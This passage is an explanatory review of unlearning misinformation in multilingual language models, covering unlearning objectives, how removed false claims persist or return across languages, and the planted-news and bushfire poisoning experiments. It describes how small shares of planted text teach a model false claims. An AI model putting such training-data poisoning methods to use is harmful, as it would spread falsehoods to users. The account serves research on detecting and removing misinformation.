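# Reappearance of misinformation in multilingual language models after unlearning

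## Unlearning, and three ways a removed claim can reappear

Unlearning means modifying a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on some chosen material. Researchers have used it mainly on private data and on dangerous or offensive content, and some now apply it to misinformation, meaning false claims that a language model learned from its training text and repeats to users. Most language models work in many languages, so a claim that no longer appears in a model's English answers may still appear in its Russian or Hausa ones. It may also return in English after someone trains the model further or compresses it to run on cheaper hardware. Most of the evidence comes from tests with invented biographies and news stories on open models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which are small by current standards.

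### How a false claim gets into a model

During training, an algorithm adjusts a language model's parameters so that, at each point in a text, the model gives a higher probability to the token (a word or part of one) that actually came next. This procedure doesn't check whether the text is true. If enough passages make the same claim, the model will tend to repeat it when asked about the subject.

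Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, reproduced this with a real rumour. In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists during the Australian bushfires. The police update for the period listed 183 people facing legal action, only 24 of them charged over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on text in which 100 passages, under 2% of the total, repeated the posts' claim, and then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Of 36 answers, 15 asserted arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 and 3 of 36 in two controls, trained on neutral text and on corrected versions of the posts respectively. Thirteen of the 15 came from prompts that did not mention arson. The rate is only a rough estimate, since the three training runs gave 5, 2 and 8 such answers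 out of 12, but no control run gave more than one.

Commercial developers do not publish their training text, so the evidence about their models is less direct. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched CulturaX, a public training corpus, for passages that overlap with articles scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They found 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part. When given the first ten words of a distinctive phrase from those articles, several commercial models completed it between 3% and almost 10% of the time, which suggests that the phrases were in their training text. State-scripted text need not be false, and the study measured how favourable the models' answers were to the government, not how accurate they were. Such text is also hard to keep out of training data. Only 12% of the matching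 documents came from a known government or news site, so a blocklist of those sites would miss most of them.

In practice, users may get more falsehoods in one language than in another. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), an audit for the news-rating company NewsGuard, tested 11 chatbots on 10 false pro-China claims, asking about each claim once neutrally and once as if it were true. The chatbots repeated the claims in 24% of English answers and 33% of Mandarin ones. For example, Mistral's chatbot answered in English that there was no credible evidence that millions of Taiwanese had petitioned for their president's impeachment, but in Mandarin it confirmed the petition and cited Chinese state media. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi, however, did worse in English. Lin and Blachez attribute the overall gap to the sources that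 chatbots draw on in each language. Unlearning could close only part of this gap, because changing a model's parameters does not remove the false web pages that a chatbot may retrieve when it answers.

### Removing a claim after training

The obvious way to keep misinformation out of a model is to filter its training text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports doing this for Russian state propaganda, with extra filtering of Russian-language text by topic. But *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety* (Lu and Koehn, 2024) points out that filters often fail on text in languages other than English, and some claims are found to be false only after the model is in use. A developer could then delete the offending text and train a new model from scratch, which *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) calls the most principled solution, but an expensive one. Unlearning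 is a less expensive substitute, a short additional round of training with an objective that pushes the model away from the unwanted text.

That round needs two collections of examples. The forget set holds the content to remove, such as articles or question-answer pairs that state the false claim. The retain set holds content the model must keep, often from the same domain, so that the developer can remove a rumour about the bushfires without damaging the model's other answers about Australia. In TOFU, a widely used benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 question-answer pairs each, the forget set is often 1% of the data, which is two authors or 40 pairs.

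The standard of success is a retrained reference, or oracle, which is a model whose training included the retain set but never the forget set. If unlearning worked completely, the unlearned model and the reference would answer alike. Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) trained such a reference for their TOFU experiments in *Multilingual Amnesia*. This was practical because the model had learned about the invented authors in a small, late round of training. For a rumour scattered through a web-scale corpus, building the reference would require the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid.

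Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues also distinguish data unlearning, which removes specific records such as personal identifiers, from concept unlearning, which targets broader content, such as a stereotype, that often has no single source in the training text. Misinformation is hard to classify as either. The arson rumour is as specific as a record, but it circulated in many wordings, and a forget set can hold only a sample of them.

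### The main objectives

Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $F$ for the forget set and $R$ for the retain set. The loss on a text $x$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it, $\ell(x;\theta) = -\log p_\theta(x)$. Ordinary training changes $\theta$ so as to lower the loss. Gradient ascent raises it on the forget set, in steps of size $\eta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\big[\ell(x;\theta)\big]$$

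Each step makes the forget-set text less probable. The trouble is that the loss has no upper limit (it goes to infinity as the probability goes to zero), so ascent that runs too long damages the model's output in general. Gradient difference adds a counterweight, which lowers the loss on the retain set at the same time:

$$\min_\theta\; -\alpha_1\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\big[\ell(x;\theta)\big] + \alpha_2\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\big[\ell(x;\theta)\big]$$

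The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set the balance between removing and keeping. Lu and Koehn used this objective with equal weights, and still had to stop early whenever the quality of the model's answers about real news fell by more than 20%. A common extension adds a third term that penalises changes to the model's original predictions on material it should keep.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) divides the current probability of a forget-set answer by its probability before unlearning, and penalises a high ratio. As the ratio approaches zero, the penalty and its gradient fade, so training does not drive the probability down without limit. SimNPO, a simplified variant, drops the comparison with the earlier model and uses the average log-probability per token, so answer length does not distort the penalty.

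In preference training towards "I don't know", the developer marks a refusal as the preferred reply to each forget-set question and the learned answer as the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then shifts probability from the learned answer to the refusal. Xiang and colleagues chose this as their main method, partly because it discourages the model from inventing a new answer to replace the lost one.

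Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. It trains the model so that forget-set text produces activations close to a fixed random direction in a middle layer, while retain-set text produces roughly the same activations as before.

All these objectives are limited in that they average only over the text in the forget set. An English forget set therefore affects the Turkish wording of the same claim only indirectly, to the extent that the model uses the same parameters for both languages. Xiang and colleagues average their objective over a chosen set of languages, so it acts directly on more languages, but it still affects languages outside that set only indirectly.

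### Removal and correction

The goal of unlearning private data, such as a stranger's home address, is for the model to withhold the true answer. A false claim is different because the question behind it often has a true answer that the model should give. Suppose several German websites falsely report that inspectors found sawdust in the bread of a bakery chain called Holt, when the inspectors found nothing wrong. A developer unlearns the claim and then asks the model what the inspectors found. The model might reply that it does not know, that they found nothing wrong, or that they found glass. None of these replies repeats the sawdust claim, but the first gives no answer, the second corrects the claim, and the third introduces a new falsehood.

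Gradient ascent does not determine which of them occurs. The probabilities of all possible replies add up to one, so any probability the sawdust reply loses must go to other replies, but the objective does not specify which. Preference training towards "I don't know" leads to silence. To get a correction, the developer has to include the true answer in the objective.

Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2025), in *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning*, did this for statements that lead a model to wrong answers, such as "swallows are fish". In simplified notation, with $B_{\text{false}}$ for the false statements and $B_{\text{true}}$ for the true ones, their objective is:

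$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{b\in B_{\text{false}}}\big[\ell(b;\theta)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{b\in B_{\text{true}}}\big[\ell(b;\theta)\big]$$

This is gradient difference with the true statements in place of the retain set. The results depend heavily on what the developer chooses to suppress. When Niwa and colleagues applied the objective to the answers alone, replacing each wrong answer with the right one, the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo corrected 92.6% of its earlier errors on one set of questions, but its accuracy on unseen questions fell from 42.9% to 39.6%. When they applied it to the underlying statements, obtained by prompting the model to explain its answers, accuracy on unseen questions rose by up to 9.6 percentage points across their three question sets. These results show that a combined objective can correct ordinary mistakes on English quiz questions, but they don't show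 that it works on misinformation.

Another approach keeps false claims in the training text, with labels, instead of removing them. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) propose training on pairs of a false claim and its correction, which make up 5–10% of the training tokens. They report that models from four open families rejected misinformation 30 points more often after this training.

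Even a successful correction can fix a model's direct answers and leave related errors in place. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false capitals ("The capital of France is Berlin") and then had a fixed procedure pick a capital from eight cards, using only the models' yes-or-no answers. Later training on the true capitals restored the direct answers but not the choices that depended on them. In the bushfire case, some models stopped giving the inflated figure of 183 but still asserted that police had arrested people for arson. A test for the number alone would have counted that as removal.

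### Four language roles

Every experiment on this subject involves up to four languages, and readers need to know which is which to interpret the results. The learning language is the language of the text from which the model learned the claim, which is German for the sawdust story. The unlearning language is the language of the forget set. If a developer who works in English translates the story into English for the forget set, the unlearning language is English, although the model learned the claim in German. The question language is the one in which a user asks, and the answer language is the one in which the model must reply. The last two are usually the same, but a user can ask in Turkish and request the answer in German, and models do not always reply in the language of the question.

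A route is one combination of question language and answer language, so five languages give 25 routes into a single model. Xiang and colleagues varied the learning, unlearning and question languages over English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, which makes 125 combinations even without varying the answer language separately. Some papers use "source language" for the learning language, while Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues use it for the unlearning language, so "transfer from the source language" can mean different things in different papers.

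### Residual access, reinforcement and return

Suppose the developer asks the model the Holt question 100 times in each of three languages at each of three stages: before unlearning, after unlearning with an English forget set, and after a later round of training on customer-service chats that never mention bread. The figures below are invented and show how many answers contain the sawdust claim.

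| Question language | Before unlearning | After unlearning in English | After the later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50 | 2 | 30 |
| German | 80 | 45 | 45 |
| Hausa | 10 | 25 | 25 |

The German row is a case of residual access. Unlearning in English weakened the claim in German but did not remove it, so the 45 of the original 80 answers that remain are not a reappearance. A tester who asked only in English would have missed them.

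In Hausa, the claim became more frequent than it was before unlearning. This is reinforcement, and for a Hausa speaker the unlearning did more harm than leaving the model alone. Lu and Koehn observed both residual access and reinforcement after unlearning planted news stories.

The English row is a case of return. The unlearning passed the developer's own test, and the claim reappeared only after a later change to the model. Researchers often cause this deliberately by briefly training the model further, to see how much the unlearning actually removed.

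Each diagnosis depends on a different comparison. Residual access is a gap between the unlearned model and the retrained reference, which would almost never give the sawdust answer. Identifying reinforcement requires a measurement in the same language from before unlearning. Without the 10 in the first column, the 25 Hausa answers would look like residual access. Identifying return requires one test immediately after unlearning and another after the later change. Preferably, the retrained reference would also receive the same later training, because if it too began to mention sawdust, the new text itself would have taught the claim.

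## The planted-news experiment in nine languages

*Learn and Unlearn* (Lu and Koehn, 2025) appears to be the first paper to report reinforcement, in which unlearning makes a false claim more frequent. Lu and Koehn taught false news stories to copies of one model, each copy in a different language. They then made the copies unlearn the stories using several forget sets, and asked about the stories in nine languages before and after unlearning. The numbers below come from *Every Language Counts* (Lu and Koehn, 2024), an earlier draft of the same study. The abstract of the conference paper states the same conclusions without numbers.

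### Planting the stories

The experiment starts from 100 news articles, one of which describes an exhibition on art and artificial intelligence at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, where visitors can watch algorithms turn their suggestions into pictures. Lu and Koehn inserted a false passage into each article and left the rest unchanged. According to the false passage in the museum story, a leaked report said that the artists' software hid symbols in some of the pictures to manipulate viewers' subconscious minds. The true story doesn't mention hidden symbols, so nothing in the training text contradicts or corrects the claim.

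GPT-4 then rewrote each true article 100 times and each false one 20 times, varying the style and the order of the content, to produce 10,000 true texts and 2,000 false ones. A translation model put the false texts into four high-resource languages (German, French, Chinese and Russian) and four low-resource languages (Javanese, Urdu, Hausa and Armenian). Lu and Koehn combined each of the nine sets of false texts, including the English originals, with the true texts, which stayed in English. They wanted to imitate a developer whose filter catches false stories in English but misses them in other languages.

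They trained a separate copy of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on each of the nine combinations. They then trained each copy on 1,000 English question-answer pairs about the true stories so that it would answer questions instead of continuing text. A tenth copy, trained on the true stories and the question-answer pairs but no false stories, served as a control and is in effect a retrained reference for the other nine.

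The experiment used a high concentration of misinformation. One text in six contained a falsehood, compared with under 2% in Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment, and every text concerned one of the same 100 stories. In a real training corpus, a rumour would be much rarer and would appear among millions of unrelated documents.

For each story, Lu and Koehn wrote one question about the true content and one about the false content, and had GPT-4 translate both into the other eight languages. Asking nine models in nine languages gave 8,100 answers about false content at each stage. GPT-4 also rated the answers about true content from 1 to 10 and judged whether the answers about false content contained the planted claim.

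The questions about false content were leading. The museum question asked what controversial discovery someone had made about the artworks, which presupposes that there was one. The counts therefore measure how often a model repeats the claim when a user steers towards it, and ordinary questions about the exhibition would probably elicit it less often. But the wording did not reveal the answer, because the control model produced almost none of the planted claims.

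### How far the claims spread before unlearning

Every model produced its falsehoods most often in the language it learned them in, in at least 60 of 100 answers. The count often exceeded 40 when both that language and the language of the question were high-resource, and was typically above 20 when either was low-resource. Stories learned in English spread more widely than those learned in any other language.

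In the most extreme case, the model that had learned the stories in Hausa repeated the planted claims in 82 of 100 answers to Hausa questions, and in at most 11 of 100 in any other language. Lu and Koehn also state that every model gave at least 20 false answers to English questions, which contradicts the figure of 11 unless they left English out of that comparison. Either way, the model repeated the claims mostly in Hausa, and a safety team working in English would have seen little of them.

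The low counts outside the learning language may occur because the model has trouble retrieving the claim when questioned in another language, or because it handles that language badly. The scores for true content suggest that poor language ability plays a part, since they were consistently above 7 out of 10 for high-resource question languages but typically only above 4 for low-resource ones. A model that handles Armenian badly will give fewer detailed answers to Armenian questions, whether true or false.

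### Four forget sets

For unlearning, Lu and Koehn used equally weighted gradient difference, with new rewrites of the false articles as the forget set and new rewrites of the true articles as the retain set. The four treatments differed mainly in the language of the forget set, which was:

- English
- the learning language
- a random mixture of 20 languages outside the original nine, from Spanish and Japanese to Dyula and Kamba, with twice as much data
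- half English and half the learning language

The next table shows the change in false answers for the first three treatments. The English column covers models that had learned the stories in another language. The last two rows exclude English and the learning language, and a dash means the draft's text gives no number for that combination.

| Question language | Forget set in English | Forget set in the learning language | Forget set in 20 other languages |
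|---|---|---|---|
| English | −90% | +11% | +30% |
| Learning language | −55% | −97% | – |
| Other high-resource | −63% | little change | +25% |
| Other low-resource | smaller fall, with some rises | −84% | +117% |

English unlearning removed 94% of the false answers about claims the model had learned in English, whatever the language of the question. When the model had learned the claims in another language, English unlearning removed 90% of the false answers to English questions, but false answers to questions in that other language fell by 55% early on and then stopped falling. In some low-resource languages, most clearly Armenian, they increased.

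By contrast, a forget set in the learning language nearly eliminated the claims in that language and greatly reduced them in low-resource languages, but barely changed the answers in high-resource languages. False answers to English questions became 11% more common.

The mixture of 20 languages produced the worst results of the four treatments, although it might seem the natural choice for a developer who does not know where a claim came from. Lu and Koehn checked three of the 20 languages and found fewer false answers, so the unlearning worked in those languages. In the original question languages, however, false answers rose in all three groups. The mixture also left few texts in each language. If the other treatments used 20 rewrites per story, or 2,000 texts, then the doubled set of 4,000 texts contained about 200 in each language, or two per story.

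The combined treatment, half English and half learning language, removed nearly all false answers in every question language, and the counts kept falling as unlearning continued. Lu and Koehn add that larger mixtures also work if they include both English and the learning language. This suggests that the 20-language treatment failed because it left out those two languages, not because it used too many. It also fits the 94% result, because when a claim is learned in English, an English forget set covers both.

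Another laboratory would struggle to repeat the treatments exactly, because the draft gives 20 rewrites per article in the main text but 10 in an appendix. The stopping rules also differ. In the main text, the limit is a 20% fall in the quality of answers about true stories. In the appendix, it is a perplexity of 150 (perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text). With gradient ascent, the stopping point strongly affects how much of a claim disappears and how much else the model loses.

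### What else the models lost

A model can stop repeating a claim because it has lost the claim, or because it can no longer answer questions properly. To check the second possibility, Lu and Koehn tested the models on translated versions of two English benchmarks, GSM (school mathematics problems) and ARC (science questions). These are the numbers of correct answers per 100 questions before and after each treatment:

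| Language of the test | Before unlearning | After combined | After English | After learning language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92 | 92 | 85 | 67 |
| German | 79 | 79 | 79 | 55 |
| Russian | 78 | 78 | 68 | 52 |
| French | 77 | 78 | 78 | 51 |
| Chinese | 77 | 75 | 67 | 30 |
| Urdu | 64 | 63 | 43 | 26 |
| Hausa | 30 | 30 | 27 | 7 |

Unlearning in the learning language alone seriously damaged the model in every language, including English. The combined treatment did almost no damage, although half of its forget set was also in the learning language. Lu and Koehn conclude that unlearning in two languages together targets the content of the stories, whereas unlearning in one language also damages the model's general command of language.

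The result supports the combined treatment, with two reservations. First, the base version of Llama 3 is hard to test this way, so Lu and Koehn repeated the whole procedure on the Instruct version, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The table therefore does not describe the models that gave the false answers in the previous section. Second, they counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly, so some of the fall, such as the drop from 30 to 7 in Hausa, may come from answers in the wrong format or language.

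### Why a claim needed two languages

Before unlearning, Lu and Koehn recorded which languages the models answered in. They left out questions in English or the learning language so that they could tell the possibilities apart. An answer could mix languages, so the rows add up to more than 100%.

| Questions | Answers containing English | Answers containing the question language | Answers containing the learning language |
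|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource, about true content | 89% | 49% | 3% |
| Low-resource, about true content | 63% | 45% | 19% |
| High-resource, about false content | 62% | 46% | 30% |

For false content, the researchers counted only answers that contained the planted claim. So if a model learned a claim in German and was asked about it in French, 30% of the answers that repeated the claim would contain at least some German. Answers to questions about false content in low-resource languages also often included the language in which the model had learned the claim.

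Lu and Koehn infer that a model can reach a claim by two routes. A question in a high-resource language draws on knowledge that the model shares between languages and usually expresses in English, so an English forget set weakens it. A question in a low-resource language more often triggers recall of the original text in the language the model read it in, so the forget set has to be in that language to work. The combined treatment blocks both routes.

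After unlearning in the learning language, false answers to low-resource questions fell by 84%. The previous table suggests that part of this drop occurred because the model became less able to answer in those languages at all, since accuracy also fell by 59% on the Urdu tests and by 77% on the Hausa tests. This cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy in Chinese fell by 61%, about as much as in Urdu, yet false answers in high-resource languages hardly changed.

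The division into high-resource and low-resource languages is also coarse. With only four languages in each group, the experiment can't separate the effect of the amount of available text from the effects of script, similarity to English or machine translation quality. The rise in Armenian after English unlearning shows how much an average over four languages can hide. Later work looks at individual combinations of languages, and Xiang and colleagues found that transfer varies widely from one combination to another.

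### Does unlearning push a claim into other languages?

Lu and Koehn attribute the rises to a difference between learning and unlearning. In their view, a model that learns a claim gradually reaches a version that is consistent across languages. Unlearning has no such end point, and it can take a shortcut that suppresses the claim in only one language. They argue that this shortcut pushes the claim into parameters that serve other languages.

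The shortcut is a plausible description of residual access. The idea that unlearning pushes the false claim into other languages is harder to accept, because no part of the objective raises the claim's probability in any language. One half of the objective lowers the probability of the false articles in the languages of the forget set, and the other half raises the probability of the true articles. If the claim becomes more frequent in Urdu, that must be a side effect of one of these changes.

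The successful treatments also count against the idea that suppressing a claim in one place pushes it into another. Unlearning an English claim in English reduced false answers by 94% whatever the question language, when the idea predicts increases in the other eight languages. Claims also nearly disappeared in the seven languages that the combined treatment didn't use, where they should have become more frequent. A simpler explanation is that the model has two ways of reaching the claim, as the answer languages suggest, and that a treatment fails when it leaves one of them open. This would explain why some claims survived, but not why some became more frequent.

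One possible cause of the rises is the retain set. The true and false versions of a story share most of their text. Write $s$ for the shared part and $f$ for the false passage, and suppose for simplicity that the false passage comes last. The loss on the false article is then the loss on $s$ plus the loss on $f$ given $s$. When both sets are in English (en), the objective that training minimises becomes:

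$$\ell(s_{\text{en}}) - \big[\ell(s_{\text{en}}) + \ell(f_{\text{en}}\mid s_{\text{en}})\big] = -\,\ell(f_{\text{en}}\mid s_{\text{en}})$$

The shared part cancels out, and the unlearning acts only on the false passage. (In practice it cancels only roughly, because GPT-4 rewrote the two versions separately.) Now put the forget set in another language, such as Hausa (ha), and keep the retain set in English:

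$$\ell(s_{\text{en}}) - \ell(s_{\text{ha}}) - \ell(f_{\text{ha}}\mid s_{\text{ha}})$$

The effects don't cancel here, because training strengthens the true museum story in English while suppressing everything about the museum in Hausa, true and false alike. Suppressing so much ordinary Hausa text could account for part of the general damage from this treatment. The extra training on the English story could also explain the 11% rise in English. The model had learned to connect the false claim with this story, so strengthening the story may make the claim easier to produce. The 20-language treatment has the same imbalance. If Lu and Koehn doubled the retain set along with the forget set, that treatment included twice as much training on the English story, which would fit its larger rise of 30%.

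This explanation is also untested. All four treatments included both halves of the objective, so none isolates the effect of the true articles. A run with only the retain set would. If false answers still rose in that run, unlearning could not have caused the rise.

The models may also have changed the language they answer in. A model that has become less likely to write Spanish, Dutch or Hindi may answer more often in the learning language, in which it produces the claim most readily. The table of answer languages doesn't show whether this happened, because it describes the models before unlearning. Measuring the same models' answer languages after the 20-language treatment would show whether they had shifted.

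### How large the rises are

A rise of 117% means the count was multiplied by 2.17. The effect on users depends on the starting count, which was low in many low-resource languages. Lu and Koehn report the percentages, but the starting counts in this table are assumptions within the ranges they give.

| Question language | Assumed false answers before, of 100 | Reported rise | False answers after | Additional false answers |
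|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50 | 30% | 65 | 15 |
| High-resource | 40 | 25% | 50 | 10 |
| Low-resource, low start | 10 | 117% | 22 | 12 |
| Low-resource, higher start | 20 | 117% | 43 | 23 |

If the low-resource count started at 10, a 117% rise would add fewer false answers than the 30% rise in English. It would still matter to Hausa speakers, who would get the claim twice as often as before, but it would not show that most of the effect was in low-resource languages.

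The method of averaging can affect the reported increase as much as the base does. Suppose questions in four low-resource languages drew 20, 20, 20 and 3 false answers before unlearning, and 20, 20, 20 and 17 afterwards. The last language rose by 467% and the others did not change, so the average of the four percentages is 117%. The total rose from 63 to 77, or only 22%. Both percentages describe the same 14 additional false answers, and counts for each language would be more informative than either.

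Chance is a weak explanation for the largest rise. With 100 questions, a count of 10 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 17, and a count of 22 has one of 15 to 31. These overlap slightly, but the group average is much more certain than any single count because it pools several models and languages. The 11% rise in English is more doubtful, since it means only about four more false answers on a base of 40. If ten answers had changed from clean to false and six from false to clean, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 45% of the time. Pooling the eight non-English models makes a chance result less likely, though all eight answered the same 100 questions. Lu and Koehn also trained only one model per learning language, and repeated training runs can differ considerably, as they did in the bushfire experiment.

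GPT-4's judging errors could also inflate small counts. Human reviewers checked ten answers for each combination of model and question language, using translation tools and without seeing GPT-4's verdicts. They found no statistically significant disagreement with GPT-4 in any language. However, ten answers per combination can reveal only high error rates. A judge that was wrong 10% of the time would have about a one-in-three chance of making no mistakes in ten answers.

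More importantly, the reviewers read answers from before unlearning, when the models still produced normal text. Unlearning by gradient ascent can garble a model's answers in several languages at once, which makes them harder to judge. Suppose 7 of 100 answers contain the claim and GPT-4 wrongly flags 3% of the rest. The count is then about 10. If garbled text raises the error rate to 10%, the count becomes about 16, over 60% higher, even though the same number of answers contain the claim. GPT-4 also had instructions to consider whether keywords were present, so it may have counted some answers that deny the claim. For example, an answer stating that nobody has found subliminal messages in the pictures still contains the phrase "subliminal messages".

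The 20-language treatment probably made the claims more frequent, given that the count rose in all three groups and the same method lowered it in the languages it targeted. The 117% figure is not a reliable measure of how much worse things become for speakers of low-resource languages in general.

### When the learning language is unknown

The combined treatment requires the developer to know the language in which the model learned the claim. A rough guess would be enough if a related language worked as well. Lu and Koehn tested this by unlearning each set of stories in a neighbouring language, such as Dutch for German, Spanish for French or Ukrainian for Russian. The results were erratic, with Dutch unlearning reducing the number of false answers to German questions by 27 and Hindi unlearning reducing the number for Urdu by only 3. Every count in the learning language had started at 60 or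 more, so these reductions were at most 45% and 5%. Unlearning with an English forget set had reduced false answers by 55% on average, so even Dutch offered no clear advantage.

The failure with Hindi is notable because speakers of everyday Hindi and Urdu can understand each other. The two languages use different scripts, whereas German and Dutch share one, but two pairs are too few to identify the cause. Another trial used traditional Chinese characters to unlearn stories written in simplified ones, and false answers to questions in low-resource languages increased. Some of the other pairs are weak tests of relatedness. Armenian and Greek, for instance, belong to separate branches of Indo-European and have different alphabets.

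A developer can instead try to detect the learning language from the model itself. Lu and Koehn propose doing this with perplexity, which for a text $x$ of $n$ tokens is:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\!\left(\frac{\ell(x;\theta)}{n}\right)$$

A perplexity of 1 means that the model predicts every token with certainty. The developer translates the claim into each candidate language and measures the perplexity of each version. Perplexity should be unusually low in the language in which the claim appeared in the training data.

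Lu and Koehn tested this on two models, one trained on the German stories and one on the Armenian stories, with an unmodified Llama 3 Instruct as a reference. They used the false articles, question-answer pairs about the false content, and answers from a model that contained that content. They measured nine languages, and the table shows the German and Armenian versions of each kind of text.

| Text | Language of the text | Untouched model | Model trained on German stories | Model trained on Armenian stories |
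|---|---|---|---|---|
| False articles | German | 2.21 | 1.21 | 3.11 |
| False articles | Armenian | 3.43 | 3.72 | 1.09 |
| Question-answer pairs | German | 14.65 | 6.94 | 13.72 |
| Question-answer pairs | Armenian | 16.00 | 3.92 | 4.31 |
| Model answers | German | 6.42 | 2.07 | 5.37 |
| Model answers | Armenian | 6.87 | 5.23 | 1.27 |

The test works with the articles and the model answers. In both models, the language in which the model had learned the stories had the lowest perplexity of the nine and the largest proportional drop from the untouched model. The comparison with the untouched model is essential because German already had the lowest perplexity for the articles in that model. Without this baseline, a tester would have wrongly concluded that a model that had never read the stories had learned them in German.

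The question-answer pairs give the wrong result for the model trained on German stories. Armenian had the lowest perplexity in that model and had dropped furthest from the baseline, from 16.00 to 3.92. Lu and Koehn conclude that perplexity is an effective way to identify the learning language, but their figures support this only for some kinds of text. A perplexity of 1.09 or 1.21 also suggests that the models had nearly memorised the articles. A developer who knows a rumour only from users' complaints wouldn't have the original wording and would have to write a description, which is closer to the question-answer pairs on which the test failed.

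The experiment also gave each model its false stories in only one language, a limitation that Lu and Koehn acknowledge. Outside the experiment, false stories often circulate in several languages at once. Lu and Koehn expect that a developer could treat such a case as a set of smaller cases, one for each language, but none of their models had learned the same claim from two languages.

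## How reappearance is scored

Most later experiments follow a procedure similar to Lu and Koehn's, but use short question-answer pairs instead of news stories:

1. Check that the model does not already know the fact.
2. Train the model on the fact in the learning language, then ask about it in every language under test.
3. Unlearn the fact with a forget set in the unlearning language.
4. Ask again in every language, and also ask about facts that the model should have kept.
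5. Put the same questions to a retrained reference.

Researchers first check that the model hadn't already learned the claim from another source. If it had read the claim on a Russian website, a Russian answer after unlearning might come from that website rather than from the researchers' English text. Questions about fictional authors largely avoid this problem. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Shao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used real events such as Hurricane Helene, but only ones that happened after Meta released Llama 3.1, the model it tested.

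The second step is to measure how much there is to remove in each language. After training, Xiang and colleagues' models scored between 82 and 99 out of 100 when asked in the learning language, but only between 4 and 16 in the other four languages, so there was little to remove in those.

Questions about facts the model should keep test whether unlearning caused general damage. Shao and colleagues paired each fact to forget with a similar one to keep, such as a fact about Hurricane Helene with one about Hurricane Milton. After gradient ascent, answers in the language used for unlearning scored 0.019 out of 1 on the facts to forget and 0.020 on the facts to keep. Because gradient ascent had destroyed both, the low score on the facts to forget is not evidence of selective removal.

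Comparing scores with those of a retrained reference model accounts for correct guesses, and it can reverse a conclusion. In the same experiment, a reference model that had never seen the facts to be forgotten still gave the exact expected answer 7.4% of the time and scored 0.208 for word overlap. For all six unlearning methods, the average scores in languages other than the unlearning language were below the reference model's, at no more than 6.5% and 0.164. Shao and colleagues conclude that forgetting transfers incompletely because these scores were higher than those in the unlearning language, but on average the models gave the facts less often than a model that had never learned them. The averages cover 90 language pairs, and some pairs did show leaks. After unlearning in Bengali with gradient difference, for instance, English answers still scored 0.519.

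### Residual access

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, combine these measurements into one number. Take a single route, and write $p_{FT}$ for the score of the fine-tuned model (the one trained on the claim, before unlearning), $p_U$ for the unlearned model and $p_O$ for the retrained reference, or oracle. Learning the claim accounts for a gain of $p_{FT} - p_O$, since the reference would get $p_O$ without it. After unlearning, $p_U - p_O$ of that gain is left. Residual access is the fraction left:

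$$R = \frac{p_U - p_O}{p_{FT} - p_O}$$

An $R$ of 0 means the unlearned model matches the reference, and an $R$ of 1 means unlearning had no effect. The next table applies the formula to the invented bakery example, assuming the reference gives the sawdust answer 2 times in 100 in every language.

| Question language | Fine-tuned | Unlearned | Reference | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50 | 2 | 2 | 0% |
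| German | 80 | 45 | 2 | 55% |
| Hausa | 10 | 25 | 2 | 288% |

A value above 100% indicates reinforcement. A value below zero means the unlearned model gives the claim less often than a model that never learned it, which can be a sign of damage.

The Hausa figure is the least reliable of the three. An error of $e$ in the unlearned score changes $R$ by $e/(p_{FT}-p_O)$. Three more sawdust answers would raise $R$ by 4 percentage points in German, where the gain was 78, but by 38 points in Hausa, where it was 8. Errors in the gain distort $R$ more. If the fine-tuned model had given the claim 5 times in Hausa instead of 10, the same 25 answers after unlearning would produce an $R$ of 767%. If it had given the claim twice, $R$ would be undefined, because the formula would divide by zero.

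Training often produces only small gains outside the learning language. Skow and colleagues score the probability that a model assigns to the expected answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Compared with the original model, training raised this score by an average of 0.82 when the question and answer were both in the learning language, but by only 0.09 when both were in another language (0.03 in the Llama models). The gap to the reference is probably smaller, because the reference has also learned how answers in this dataset are usually worded. If the gap is 0.03, an error of 0.01 moves $R$ by 33 points. On these routes, gradient difference removed an average of 110.5% of the access gained. The figure exceeds 100% because the scores fell below the reference.

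One remedy is to leave out languages in which the model gained too little. Skow and colleagues count a language as having sufficient access if the fine-tuned score is at least 0.10 and the gain is at least 0.05. Just over half of the languages meet this standard, but only 30% do for Llama. However, this filter excludes languages in which a claim started out rare, and Lu and Koehn's largest percentage rises probably came from languages like these. A plain difference in scores can include those languages because it doesn't require division.

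Xiang and colleagues report plain differences with confidence intervals, and some of these intervals are so wide that a ratio would mean little. For example, their model that had learned in English scored 14 on Chinese questions, and unlearning in English lowered this score by 4 ± 5. If a reference had scored 5, $R$ would be 56%, with a range from 0% to 111%.

### Comparing methods at equal forgetting

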